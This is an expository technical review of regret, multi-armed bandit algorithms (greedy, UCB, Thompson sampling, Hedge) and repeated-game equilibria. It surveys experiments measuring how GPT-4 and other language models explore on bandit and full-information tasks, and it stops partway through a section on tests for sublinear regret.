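# Regret and exploration in language-model agents: evidence from bandits and repeated games

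## Regret, bandits and repeated games

Regret is the reward an agent loses over a series of choices by not playing the best fixed option every time. Statisticians and game theorists use it to judge procedures that have to learn while they act, such as a clinical trial that assigns patients to treatments as results come in. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to language models. They give a model the same simple choice repeatedly, report the result of each choice in the prompt (the text the model receives), and calculate the model's regret. Most of these tests use either bandit problems, where the rewards come from chance, or repeated games, where the rewards depend on what other players do.

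### The bandit problem

A bandit is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, in which the player sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently, so each option is called an arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic version, which has K arms and T rounds. In each round the player picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's probability distribution. The distributions stay the same, and the player doesn't know them in advance. If the reward can only be 1 or 0, the arm's success rate describes its distribution completely.

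The player learns nothing about arms it doesn't choose, which makes the problem difficult. Medical trials were the original application. If a doctor always prescribes the drug with the best record so far, they may never find out that another drug is better but did poorly by chance in its first patients. But testing all the drugs equally gives many patients an inferior one. Exploration means choosing an arm to learn about it, exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best so far, and a good player has to do some of each.

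A language model can play a bandit game entirely through text. The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tells the model that it is in a room with five coloured buttons. Each button gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability, and the goal is to earn the largest total over a stated number of presses. The prompt then lists the results so far, for instance that blue gave 1 and green gave 0, and asks for the next colour. An ordinary program reads the model's answer, draws a reward at that button's success rate, adds the result to the list and sends the whole prompt again, so a game of 100 rounds takes 100 separate queries. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the game, so the model can learn about the buttons only from the prompt.

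The record can be a raw history, which lists every past choice and reward, or a summarised history, which gives only the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Some experimenters ask the model to give a probability for each button instead of naming one colour, and let the program draw the choice.

### Regret with fixed averages

Let $\mu(a)$ be the average reward of arm $a$, let $\mu^*$ be the largest of these averages, and let $a_t$ be the arm that the player picks in round $t$. Regret after $T$ rounds is

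$$R(T) = \mu^* \, T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

The first term is the total reward the best arm would bring in on average over the whole game, and the second is the total the chosen arms bring in on average. Because regret uses these averages rather than the rewards received, a player who pulls a bad arm and happens to win still incurs regret. The difference $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$, called the gap of arm $a$, is the amount each pull of that arm adds to regret. An experimenter who knows the true averages can therefore compute regret from the number of times each arm was pulled. These counts vary from run to run because the player's choices respond to chance rewards, so theorems usually concern the expected value of $R(T)$.

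The most important property of regret is how it grows with the number of rounds, $T$. A player who always picks at random loses the same amount per round on average, so its regret grows linearly, doubling when the number of rounds doubles. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average per round, $R(T)/T$, goes to zero. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per round. The usual term for sublinear regret is "no-regret", which is a little misleading because the total may keep rising forever.

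As Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) recount in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret in a bandit must grow at least logarithmically for a player who wants to do well whatever the arms' true averages are. An arm with a poor record may have been unlucky, so the player must keep rechecking it, though more and more rarely.

### The greedy rule, UCB and Thompson sampling

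The greedy rule is the simplest way to play. The agent pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, so it only exploits after the opening pulls.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, corrects this by adding a bonus to the average of any arm with few pulls. In the version of Auer and colleagues, UCB1, the player again starts by pulling every arm once. After $n$ rounds in total it gives each arm the index

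$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the arm's average so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pulled it. It then pulls the arm with the highest index. The bonus is about half the width of a confidence interval, which makes the index an optimistic estimate, near the top of what the data still allow. An arm can earn a high index by paying well or by being little known. Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus, and each round spent elsewhere raises it slightly through the term $\ln n$, so that no arm stays out for ever. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who used UCB as a yardstick for language models, replaced $2 \ln n$ by 1, a heuristic with a good record in practice.

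Thompson sampling, introduced in a 1933 paper, uses randomness to explore. The player starts with a prior belief about each arm, commonly that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reward. With this prior, the belief after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. In every round, the player draws one random success rate from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and exploration declines without a preset schedule.

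### Why the greedy rule fails

Suppose two arms have success rates 0.6 and 0.4, and the player tries each one once. The good arm gives 0 with probability 0.4 and the bad arm gives 1 with probability 0.4, so both happen together with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The greedy rule then pulls the bad arm, because its average is 1 and the good arm's is 0. Later failures will bring the bad arm's average down towards 0.4, but its first success keeps that average above 0, so the player never pulls the good arm again.

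Each such round adds the gap of 0.2 to regret, so this case alone permanently contributes 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 per round to expected regret. The true figure is higher because other openings can also lock out the good arm. If both first pulls fail, which has probability 0.24, the averages tie at 0, and the first arm to succeed gets every later pull. With random tie-breaking, that is the bad arm with probability 0.4, which brings the chance of permanently locking out the good arm to at least 0.256.

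Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the term "suffix failure" for a run in which the agent never chooses the best arm again after a given round. They point out that a longer opening phase does not eliminate these failures. With $n$ opening pulls of each arm, the probability of failure falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many pulls reduce it about tenfold at best. The greedy rule does fine when there is little noise, and with a gap of 1 it cannot fail.

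The other two rules recover from the same unlucky start. Under UCB1, the good arm's bonus keeps growing while the bad arm's shrinks. Even if the bad arm pays 1 every time, the worst case for recovery, the good arm's index after six rounds is about 1.89 and the bad arm's is about 1.85, so the seventh pull goes to the good arm. Thompson sampling can recover sooner, because the good arm has a one-in-six chance of producing the higher draw in the round right after the unlucky start.

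UCB1's regret grows at most logarithmically for the following reason. Suppose each arm's observed average is within one bonus of its true average, which fails only rarely. The good arm's index is then at least its true average, and the bad arm's index is at most its true average plus two bonuses. The player can therefore prefer the bad arm only while twice that arm's bonus is at least the gap $\Delta$ between the true averages, which ends once the bad arm has had $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ pulls. With a gap of 0.2, this is $200 \ln n$ pulls, each losing 0.2 on average, for a total of $40 \ln n$. The rare exceptions add less than 1, and the theorem of Auer and colleagues bounds the total at about $40 \ln n + 0.86$.

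| Rounds | Greedy rule: regret at least | UCB1: regret at most | Bad arm in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 185 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 369 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 461 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 553 | 200,000 |

The first row covers 100 rounds, a typical length for a test of a language model. At that length, the guarantee for UCB1 is uninformative because it limits the loss to 185, when no player can lose more than 20. It becomes informative only at about 1,500 rounds. UCB usually does far better than its guarantee, but the long-run difference between the rules may still not show in a short run, because a lucky greedy player can earn as much as a careful explorer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found total reward too noisy at 100 rounds to separate good methods from bad ones.

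Too much exploration also increases regret. In the same example, a player who always picks between the two arms at random loses 0.1 per round on average. A common compromise is the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the greedy rule. If ε stays constant, regret still grows linearly, because the player keeps choosing worse arms at the same rate. Letting ε shrink like $t^{-1/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. UCB and Thompson sampling achieve regret of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ even on the hardest problems, because they direct their exploration to arms that might still be the best.

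### Rewards without fixed averages

Fixed averages describe slot machines better than they describe markets or opponents. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped all statistical assumptions about how the payoffs arise. The rewards may then follow any sequence, including one that an adversary has designed to mislead the player. There are no true averages to compare with any more, so the benchmark becomes the single action that would have earned the most on the sequence that actually occurred. If $r_t(a)$ is what action $a$ pays in round $t$, external regret is

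$$R_{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

"Regret" without an adjective means this quantity or, in a bandit with fixed averages, the expected-reward version given earlier. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition with losses in place of rewards, and lets the player choose a probability for each action instead of picking one action. Under the paper's definition, an algorithm is no-regret only if its regret grows sublinearly on every possible sequence of losses. This is a much stronger property than low regret on the sequences tested in an experiment.

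The best fixed action can be a weak benchmark. If two actions alternate between rewards of 1 and 0, so that one gives 1 whenever the other gives 0, repeating either action earns about $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. A player who spots the pattern can earn $T$ and so have negative regret. Dynamic regret, a stricter measure, compares the player's reward in each round with that of the best action for that round, but no player can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret if there is no limit on how much the rewards vary over time.

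The difficulty of the task also depends on what the player sees after each round. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the reward of the action it took. Full-information feedback also includes the rewards that the other actions would have given. Slivkins illustrates the difference with a news website, whose operator can't tell whether a visitor would have clicked on another headline, and an investor, who can look up the day's change in every stock. A shop testing prices falls in between, since a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one.

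With full-information feedback, a player has no reason to explore, because every choice reveals the same information. Low regret in this setting is therefore no evidence that a model explores well. A standard way to run a full-information algorithm on bandit feedback is to estimate the loss of every action. The player divides the loss it observed by the probability of choosing that action, and enters 0 for all the others. These estimates are correct on average because the division gives rarely chosen actions more weight when they are chosen.

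### Follow-the-leader and its variants

The full-information counterpart of the greedy rule is follow-the-leader, which picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. Park and colleagues give an example, taken from a textbook by Elad Hazan, where this rule does badly. In the first round, action 1 loses 5 and action 2 loses nothing. After that, a loss of 10 alternates between the two actions, starting with action 2. From the second round onward, the action with the lowest total is always the one about to lose 10, so follow-the-leader loses 10 every round. Either fixed action loses 10 only every other round, so regret grows by about 5 per round.

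Every deterministic rule is open to this kind of trap, since an adversary who knows the rule can work out the next choice and make it the costly one. Follow-the-perturbed-leader escapes by adding random noise to each action's total before picking the lowest. Follow-the-regularised-leader replaces the single pick with a set of probabilities $\pi$, which it chooses so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \langle \ell_i, \pi \rangle + \psi(\pi).$$

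Here $\ell_i$ lists the losses of all actions in round $i$. The sum is the expected total loss from playing $\pi$ in every round so far, and $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the probabilities from jumping to one action as soon as it has the lowest total loss. If the penalty is negative entropy, each action's probability falls exponentially with its total loss. This method is called Hedge. Follow-the-perturbed-leader produces the same probabilities if its noise follows a Gumbel distribution. With suitable tuning, both methods keep external regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ on every sequence of losses.

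### Repeated games, swap regret and equilibrium

In a repeated game, several players choose at the same time, round after round, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions. Each player faces the problem of arbitrary rewards again, because the others' actions in a round determine the payoff of every action it could have chosen. External regret holds the others' actions fixed, although real opponents might have reacted to different play. Policy regret accounts for such reactions.

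External regret can miss obvious mistakes. Suppose a player has three actions and faces two kinds of round in equal number. In the first kind it plays A and earns 0.5, while B would have paid 0 and C would have paid 1. In the second kind it plays B and earns 0.5, while A and C would have paid 0. Over the whole game it averages 0.5 per round, the same as always playing C and more than always playing A or B, so its external regret is zero. Yet it should plainly have played C whenever it played A. Swap regret picks this up. It is the most that the player could have gained by replacing every use of each action with some other action, according to one fixed rule $\phi$:

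$$R_{\text{swap}}(T) = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ r_t(\phi(a_t)) - r_t(a_t) \bigr].$$

In the example, swap regret is $T/4$, which comes from replacing A with C and leaving B unchanged. External regret is the special case in which $\phi$ maps every action to the same replacement, so swap regret is always at least as large as external regret.

Both measures have a direct link to equilibrium, the game theorist's term for a pattern of play that no player can improve on alone. Let $p$ be the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred, and let $u_i$ be player $i$'s payoff. Dividing player $i$'s external regret by $T$ gives

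$$\max_{b} \, \mathbb{E}_p[u_i(b, a_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_p[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})],$$

where $a_i$ is the player's own action, $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, and $b$ is the single action put in its place. If this difference goes to zero or below for every player, then in the limit nobody could have done better under $p$ by committing to one action in advance. That condition defines a coarse correlated equilibrium. Players with no external regret therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

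The same step with swap regret leads to a smaller set, the correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating even after learning the action assigned to it. The usual example is a traffic light, where a driver who sees red and knows that the cross traffic sees green does best to stop. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, trace these results from Hannan's first algorithms for external regret in 1957 to Blum and Mansour's work on swap regret in 2007.

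The results concern the frequencies of play, which may keep drifting within the set without settling on one point. They also require every player to have vanishing regret, so they guarantee nothing about equilibrium when only some players do. Neither set is generally the same as the set of Nash equilibria, in which players choose independently of one another. In two-player zero-sum games, however, the average strategies of players with no external regret do approach a Nash equilibrium.

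### Regret as a test of agents

Park and colleagues propose measuring language-model agents by their regret, partly because of this link between how one agent learns and what a group of agents will end up doing. They also value regret because it applies in environments that change arbitrarily, where there is no fixed answer key. Economists had already used no-regret learning to model how people play games.

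Another advantage of regret is that an observer can measure it while knowing little about the agent. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) note in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that both external and swap regret can be computed from a transcript of play, or just from the frequency of each combination of actions, without the order of the rounds. To check directly whether an agent maximises expected utility, an observer would have to know or infer the probabilities and values behind its choices. Computing regret requires no access to the agent's beliefs, so low regret does not by itself show that those beliefs are coherent. The observer does need to know the payoffs of the actions that the agent did not take. These are easy to supply in an experiment with invented buttons, but nobody has them for most real decisions.

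## GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

The game with coloured buttons comes from a study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that shaped most later work on exploration in language models. They asked whether a general-purpose model explores when it can learn only from the prompt. Other researchers had already got similar networks to explore by training them on records of reinforcement-learning agents. That kind of training is expensive, and we can't infer from its success what a model trained on ordinary text will do. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a compressed version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. All three date from 2023, and the results are about models of that generation.

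### The games and the prompts

In the main game, the "hard" bandit, one of five buttons gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so a player who presses buttons at random has an average regret of 0.16 per round. The "easy" bandit has four buttons, one with a success rate of 0.75 and three with 0.25. Most games lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt stated the length.

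Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompts from five choices with two options each.

| Element | Basic prompt | Alternative | Why the alternative might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Coloured buttons | Advertisements shown to website visitors | Websites often use bandit algorithms, so the model may recall them |
| Hint | None | A suggestion to explore | It may also bring bandit algorithms to mind |
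| History | Raw | Summarised | The model may make arithmetic mistakes, or not think of computing averages |
| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm | The model may know a good mix but be unable to draw from it at random |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Chain of thought, or written reasoning before the answer | It helps on many other tasks |

The hint is weaker in the buttons scenario, where the prompt only adds the words "You are a bandit algorithm". The advertising prompt explains that a good strategy has to balance exploration and exploitation.

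The experimenters also varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any exploration has to come from how the model handles the history. At temperature 1 the output varies, but the model may still choose the same button. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning it was supposed to write, so the experimenters added prompts for it with "reinforced" chain of thought, which repeat the instruction to think step by step at the end.

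Cost limited the number of runs. GPT-4 was about ten times as expensive as GPT-3.5, so it played the hard buttons game with only 10 of its 72 possible combinations of prompt and temperature, 10 times each. GPT-3.5 had 20 runs per combination and Llama 2 had 10. UCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule cost almost nothing to run, so they had 1,000 runs each.

### Measuring failure without using reward

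Total reward is mostly noise with so few runs. The median total over 100 rounds was about 51 for UCB, 49.5 for Thompson sampling and 48 for the greedy rule. The rewards behave like coin flips, and the sum of 100 has a standard deviation of about 4.9. Even an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5, which is as large as the difference between Thompson sampling and the greedy rule.

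Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked instead at which arms the player chose. Their first measure, the suffix failure frequency at round $t$, is the share of the $N$ runs with a suffix failure from that round on. With $a^*$ for the best arm, this is

$$\text{SuffFail}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \, \#\{\text{runs with } a_s \neq a^* \text{ for all } s = t, \dots, T\}.$$

The failure frequency is mostly reported at half-time, so a game of 100 rounds counts as a failure if the player never presses the best button in the second half. This is only a proxy for permanent failure, since the player might return to that button in round 101. It is a reasonable one, because a player who doesn't press the best button gets no new evidence that it is the best. The frequency was 0.48 for the greedy rule, 0.02 for UCB and 0.01 for Thompson sampling. Ten runs are enough to detect a difference of that size.

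*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) proves that if agents have a fixed chance of giving up on a good arm after a few plays, their regret, averaged over the possible success rates, grows linearly.

A player who chooses at random almost never has a suffix failure. The chance of missing one button out of five for 50 rounds in a row is about 1 in 70,000. The second measure exists to catch this kind of play. For each run, take the arm that the player chose least often and compute its share of all rounds. Then average this share over the runs and multiply by the number of arms, $K$:

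$$K \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_a \frac{n_a^{(j)}}{T},$$

where $n_a^{(j)}$ is the number of times the player chose arm $a$ in run $j$. The result is 1 if the player chose all arms equally often, and 0 if every run left out at least one arm. UCB scored 0.18 after 100 rounds and Thompson sampling 0.28, which means that their least-pressed buttons got about four and six presses. The study sets no cut-off. A uniform-like failure is a score that stays well above these yardsticks and doesn't fall as the game goes on, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

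### Half the runs lost the best button

With the basic prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in 5 of its 10 runs, about the same rate as the greedy rule. Even so, its median reward of about 52.5 was higher than that of UCB or Thompson sampling.

The two results are consistent because the runs fell into two groups. In some, GPT-4 found the best button early and pressed it almost every time, while in others it hardly pressed that button at all. The median of ten runs depends only on the middle two, so it doesn't show how badly the worst runs went. Thompson sampling used many of its 100 rounds to check the five buttons, and such a short game left it little time to benefit from what it learned. If half of all runs give up on the best button for good, expected regret grows by at least 0.1 per round. At that minimum rate, the loss is only 10 over 100 rounds, but it keeps growing in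 longer games.

To check this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. More than 60% of the runs had a suffix failure, and the average reward was now clearly below that of the good algorithms. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (*DORA Explorer*, 2026) found the same connection between suffix failures and poor performance in a smaller, later model, Llama-3.1 8B, on a similar 500-round bandit. At temperature 0, the model had suffix failures in 90% of runs and an average regret of 90, compared with 48.5 for the greedy rule and 17.6 for UCB. At temperature 1.5, the suffix failures disappeared and regret fell to 34.6, still about twice that of UCB.

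The next table shows the results for all ten GPT-4 combinations on the hard buttons game. Median reward is on a scale where 0 is the expected result of always pressing a bad button and 1 is the expected result of always pressing the best one. The last column is the share of rounds in which the player made the same choice as the greedy rule would.

| Player, 100 rounds | Median reward | Suffix failures at half-time | Least-chosen arm (rescaled) | Greedy choices |
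|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Basic, answer as probabilities | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Basic + reasoning | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Basic + summary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
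| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning, answer as probabilities | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hint, summary, reinforced reasoning | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Adding the hint, the summary or the reasoning alone didn't reduce suffix failures. The last column suggests that the failures had more than one cause. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average only about half the time, so it wasn't following the greedy rule, even though it failed about as often as that rule does. In individual runs, it stayed with one button for long stretches. With the summary added, it chose the button with the best average 99% of the time, which matches the greedy rule almost exactly. The summary plausibly fixed the arithmetic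 but not the lack of exploration.

### Nearly uniform choices

GPT-4 had no suffix failures when it gave a probability for each button and the program drew the choice, but random draws make such failures unlikely. Even if the best button has a constant probability of only 0.1, the chance that it comes up at least once in 50 rounds is over 99%. GPT-4's problem was that it kept spreading its choices. Its least-pressed button got about 8 of the 100 presses with the basic version of this prompt, and about 10 with the hint, summary and reasoning added. An equal split would give each button 20.

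Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic version and a version with summarised history to 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each. The least-chosen button's share of choices didn't fall in either version, and the reward was clearly lower than that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

Changing the scenario could shift GPT-4's failure from nearly uniform play to fully greedy play. When the basic prompt and the prompt with every addition described advertisements instead of buttons, GPT-4 left at least one advertisement untried in every run and always chose one with the best average so far. With each prompt, it abandoned the best advertisement in two of three runs. Three runs per prompt are weak evidence by themselves, but this is a large change in behavior for a change of story.

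### The other models and the easy bandit

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse. Of the 50 combinations of prompt and temperature tested on the hard buttons game across the three models, 45 had suffix failures in at least 15% of runs. Four of the other five had few or no suffix failures because they chose buttons almost uniformly. Only GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and reinforced reasoning had neither problem.

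With the same three prompt elements that worked for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 failed in 85% of runs, far more often than the greedy rule. It always chose the button with the best average so far but, unlike the greedy rule, didn't try every button first. Picking one of the five buttons at random and never switching would fail 80% of the time, so GPT-3.5 did no better than that.

On the easy bandit, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in the buttons scenario with any of the nine prompts tested. But each prompt had only three runs, and even the greedy rule, which fails 19% of the time here, would get through three runs without a failure more than half the time. More basically, this bandit rewards greedy play. The greedy rule's median reward was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for UCB and 0.84 for Thompson sampling, and most of the GPT-4 prompts led to greedy choices in more than 90% of rounds. Good results on an easy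 bandit are therefore weak evidence of exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give this as the reason GPT-4 looked good at bandits on the SmartPlay benchmark, whose version has two arms with a gap of 0.6.

### The prompt that worked

The successful prompt describes GPT-4 as a bandit algorithm, summarises the history and includes two instructions to think step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in 10 runs, and its median reward equalled Thompson sampling's.

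Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran it 40 more times, for 200 rounds each, alongside a copy that differed only in giving the raw history.

| Player, 200 rounds | Median reward | Suffix failures at half-time | Least-chosen arm (rescaled) | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| UCB | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Greedy rule | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
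| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, same prompt with raw history | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

They count the summarised version as a success and the raw version as a failure, and conclude that the summary was essential. In the plots of single runs, the summarised version looks like Thompson sampling, with nearly every run slowly shifting towards the best button. The raw version looks like UCB, except in the runs that stop choosing the best button altogether.

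The results support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. One failure in 40 runs is far below the greedy rule's rate, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But the summary prompt had 1 failure and the raw-history prompt had 5. If their true failure rates were the same, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The same is true of the reinforced reasoning, which had 0 failures in 10 runs, compared with 3 in 10 for the ordinary version.

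The success is also less clear-cut than the label suggests. The prompt had the lowest median reward in the second table, below even the greedy rule. This could be because GPT-4 was exploring in a way that would increase its reward later, as Thompson sampling does, but 200 rounds are too few to tell. Between 100 and 200 rounds, its score for the least-chosen arm fell from 0.33 to 0.29, while Thompson sampling's fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and UCB's from 0.18 to 0.12. By the study's criterion, GPT-4 was still leaning slightly towards uniform play. With this prompt, it played only the hard bandit, and only with buttons.

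### Too greedy or too uniform?

Looking at single decisions might reveal the cause of the failures, and would take much less computation than playing whole games. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. They generated 30-round histories on the hard bandit using random choice, UCB or Thompson sampling. They showed the model 50 histories of each kind and asked it for one more choice. For comparison, they had UCB and Thompson sampling make the next choice in the same histories. They counted how often the model and each algorithm picked a button with the best average so far, and how often they picked one of the least-pressed buttons.

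Two of the four prompts were fairly easy to classify. With the basic prompt plus a summary, GPT-3.5 picked the button with the best average in 82% to 94% of cases, which looks too greedy. With the basic prompt plus the hint, it did so in only 18% to 22%, about the rate expected from choosing among the five buttons at random. The basic prompt alone and the version with reasoning were harder to classify. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged that both fell within the range of the two good algorithms, although both prompts fail in full games. That judgment is generous to the basic prompt, with which the model picked the button with the best average in 34% of the random histories, compared with 60% for Thompson sampling and 84% for UCB.

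The baselines' own rates of exploration varied too much between histories to settle the matter. UCB picked a least-pressed button in 46% of the random histories but in only 9% of the histories that UCB had generated. UCB usually neglects a button for good reason, whereas a button in a random history has few presses by chance. The correct rate of exploration therefore depends on the history that leads up to the choice. In a real game, the model also produces that history itself, so an early mistake affects all its later decisions. A test on histories the model didn't produce leaves out this effect.

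Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the difficulty of telling good and bad players apart this way "a non-trivial finding". The test also provides no direct evidence about GPT-4, which wasn't included. Later work made more progress with other models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), for example, distinguishes greediness in Google's Gemma 2 models from a tendency to repeat the most frequent action in the prompt.

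### Two readings of one success

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the result both a positive and a negative reading. The positive reading is that GPT-4 could explore but needed the right prompt. They tried only 32 of the many possible prompts, so others may work as well or better. Park and colleagues later found a second success on the same hard bandit, over 100 rounds. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o avoided both types of failure when they reasoned first, answered with probabilities and saw a history in which a program had divided each observed loss by the probability of the choice. Without that division, GPT-4 chose more uniformly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

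The wording of the prompt also affects regret. In *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) took two of the 32 prompts and had a language model rephrase the task description and the instructions in many ways. During play, an algorithm for bandits with arbitrary rewards chose among the versions, favouring those with higher predicted rewards. This clearly lowered the regret of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, with both prompts on both the easy and the hard bandit. Some of the poor results in the original study may therefore reflect the wording of its prompts. Rewording can improve such an agent, but an agent whose exploration depends on phrasing may also stop exploring when someone edits the prompt.

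The case for the negative reading is that in both successes a program processed the history before the model saw it. This is trivial for five buttons, because five counts and five averages contain all the information the past rewards provide about the buttons. It is much harder when the best choice depends on the situation. With five advertisements and 1,000 types of visitor, there are 5,000 averages to keep, and 10,000 visits provide a mean of only two observations for each. A useful summary would have to generalise across visitors, for instance by fitting a regression, and whoever designs that has already solved a good part of the problem. This is why Krishnamurthy and colleagues expected that complex tasks might require training the models to explore.

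The negative reading seems better supported for the models of 2023. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed in five of ten runs, so its failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 80%. This result still rules out exploration as reliable as Thompson sampling's, which would produce it less than once in ten million attempts. The positive reading depends on a prompt that worked in one scenario on one bandit, and the study doesn't establish which parts of the prompt mattered.

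*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes early commitment in later models too, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same split between very good and very bad runs in agents that had to choose which of two other agents to rely on. Reasoning models have done better on some tasks. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance in a game of combining elements, and OpenAI's o1 did better still. But in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces and still searched close to known options.

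## Language models that see every option's payoff

A model that does badly on a bandit may be failing to explore or making poor use of the rewards it has seen. Full-information feedback rules out the first explanation, because the model sees the reward every action would have given. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several other models with this feedback before moving on to repeated games. Regret was low on most of the loss sequences, but on two simple ones Park and colleagues could not show that it grows sublinearly.

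### The protocol and the loss sequences

The prompt describes a decision problem of 25 rounds, and in each round the model gives a probability for each action. After each round, a program adds the rewards of all the actions to the prompt, so the next query contains the full history. According to the prompt, an external system sets the rewards, which may change from round to round but don't depend on the model's choices. The stated goal is to maximize total expected reward. The prompt doesn't mention regret or include advice on how to use the history. It uses rewards where the analysis uses losses, but the two differ only in sign.

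Regret comes directly from the model's probabilities, so lucky draws can't affect it. There were two actions, and losses lay between 0 and 10. Park and colleagues generated the sequences in four ways:

- **Uniform:** each action has its own range, and its loss in each round is a random number from that range.
- **Gaussian:** each action has its own average, and its loss is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
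- **Linear trend:** each action's loss moves in a straight line from a random starting value to a random final value.
- **Periodic:** each action's loss follows a sine wave with its own random frequency and phase.

The baselines were Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader with Gaussian noise, both with tuned settings. GPT-4's regret was sublinear in most cases by the study's tests, and sometimes lower than both baselines' regret. GPT-3.5 and two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, also passed these tests in most cases but had higher regret.

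The wording of the prompt mattered much less than in the bandit experiments. Regret stayed about the same when Park and colleagues removed the worked examples or the number of rounds from the prompt, or when they added hints, such as to explore for the first several rounds and then choose greedily.

In the explanations quoted in the study, the models add up or average past rewards and then deliberately spread probability across the actions. In one case, the reward for action 0 had been about 3.5 higher than for action 1 in each of five rounds. The model still gave action 1 a probability of 0.2 to avoid becoming predictable to an opponent. If it kept doing this, its regret would grow linearly, by about 0.7 per round.

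### Two tests for sublinear regret

No finite run can show directly that average regret goes to zero, so Park and colleagues proposed two substitutes.

The first is a sign test on the average regret, $R(t)/t$. It counts how many times the average falls from one round to the next. A run of $T$ rounds has $T-1$ such steps. If each step were no more likely to be a fall than a rise, the probability of at least $s$ falls would be at most

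$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}} \sum_{k=s}^{T-1} \binom{T-1}{k}.$$

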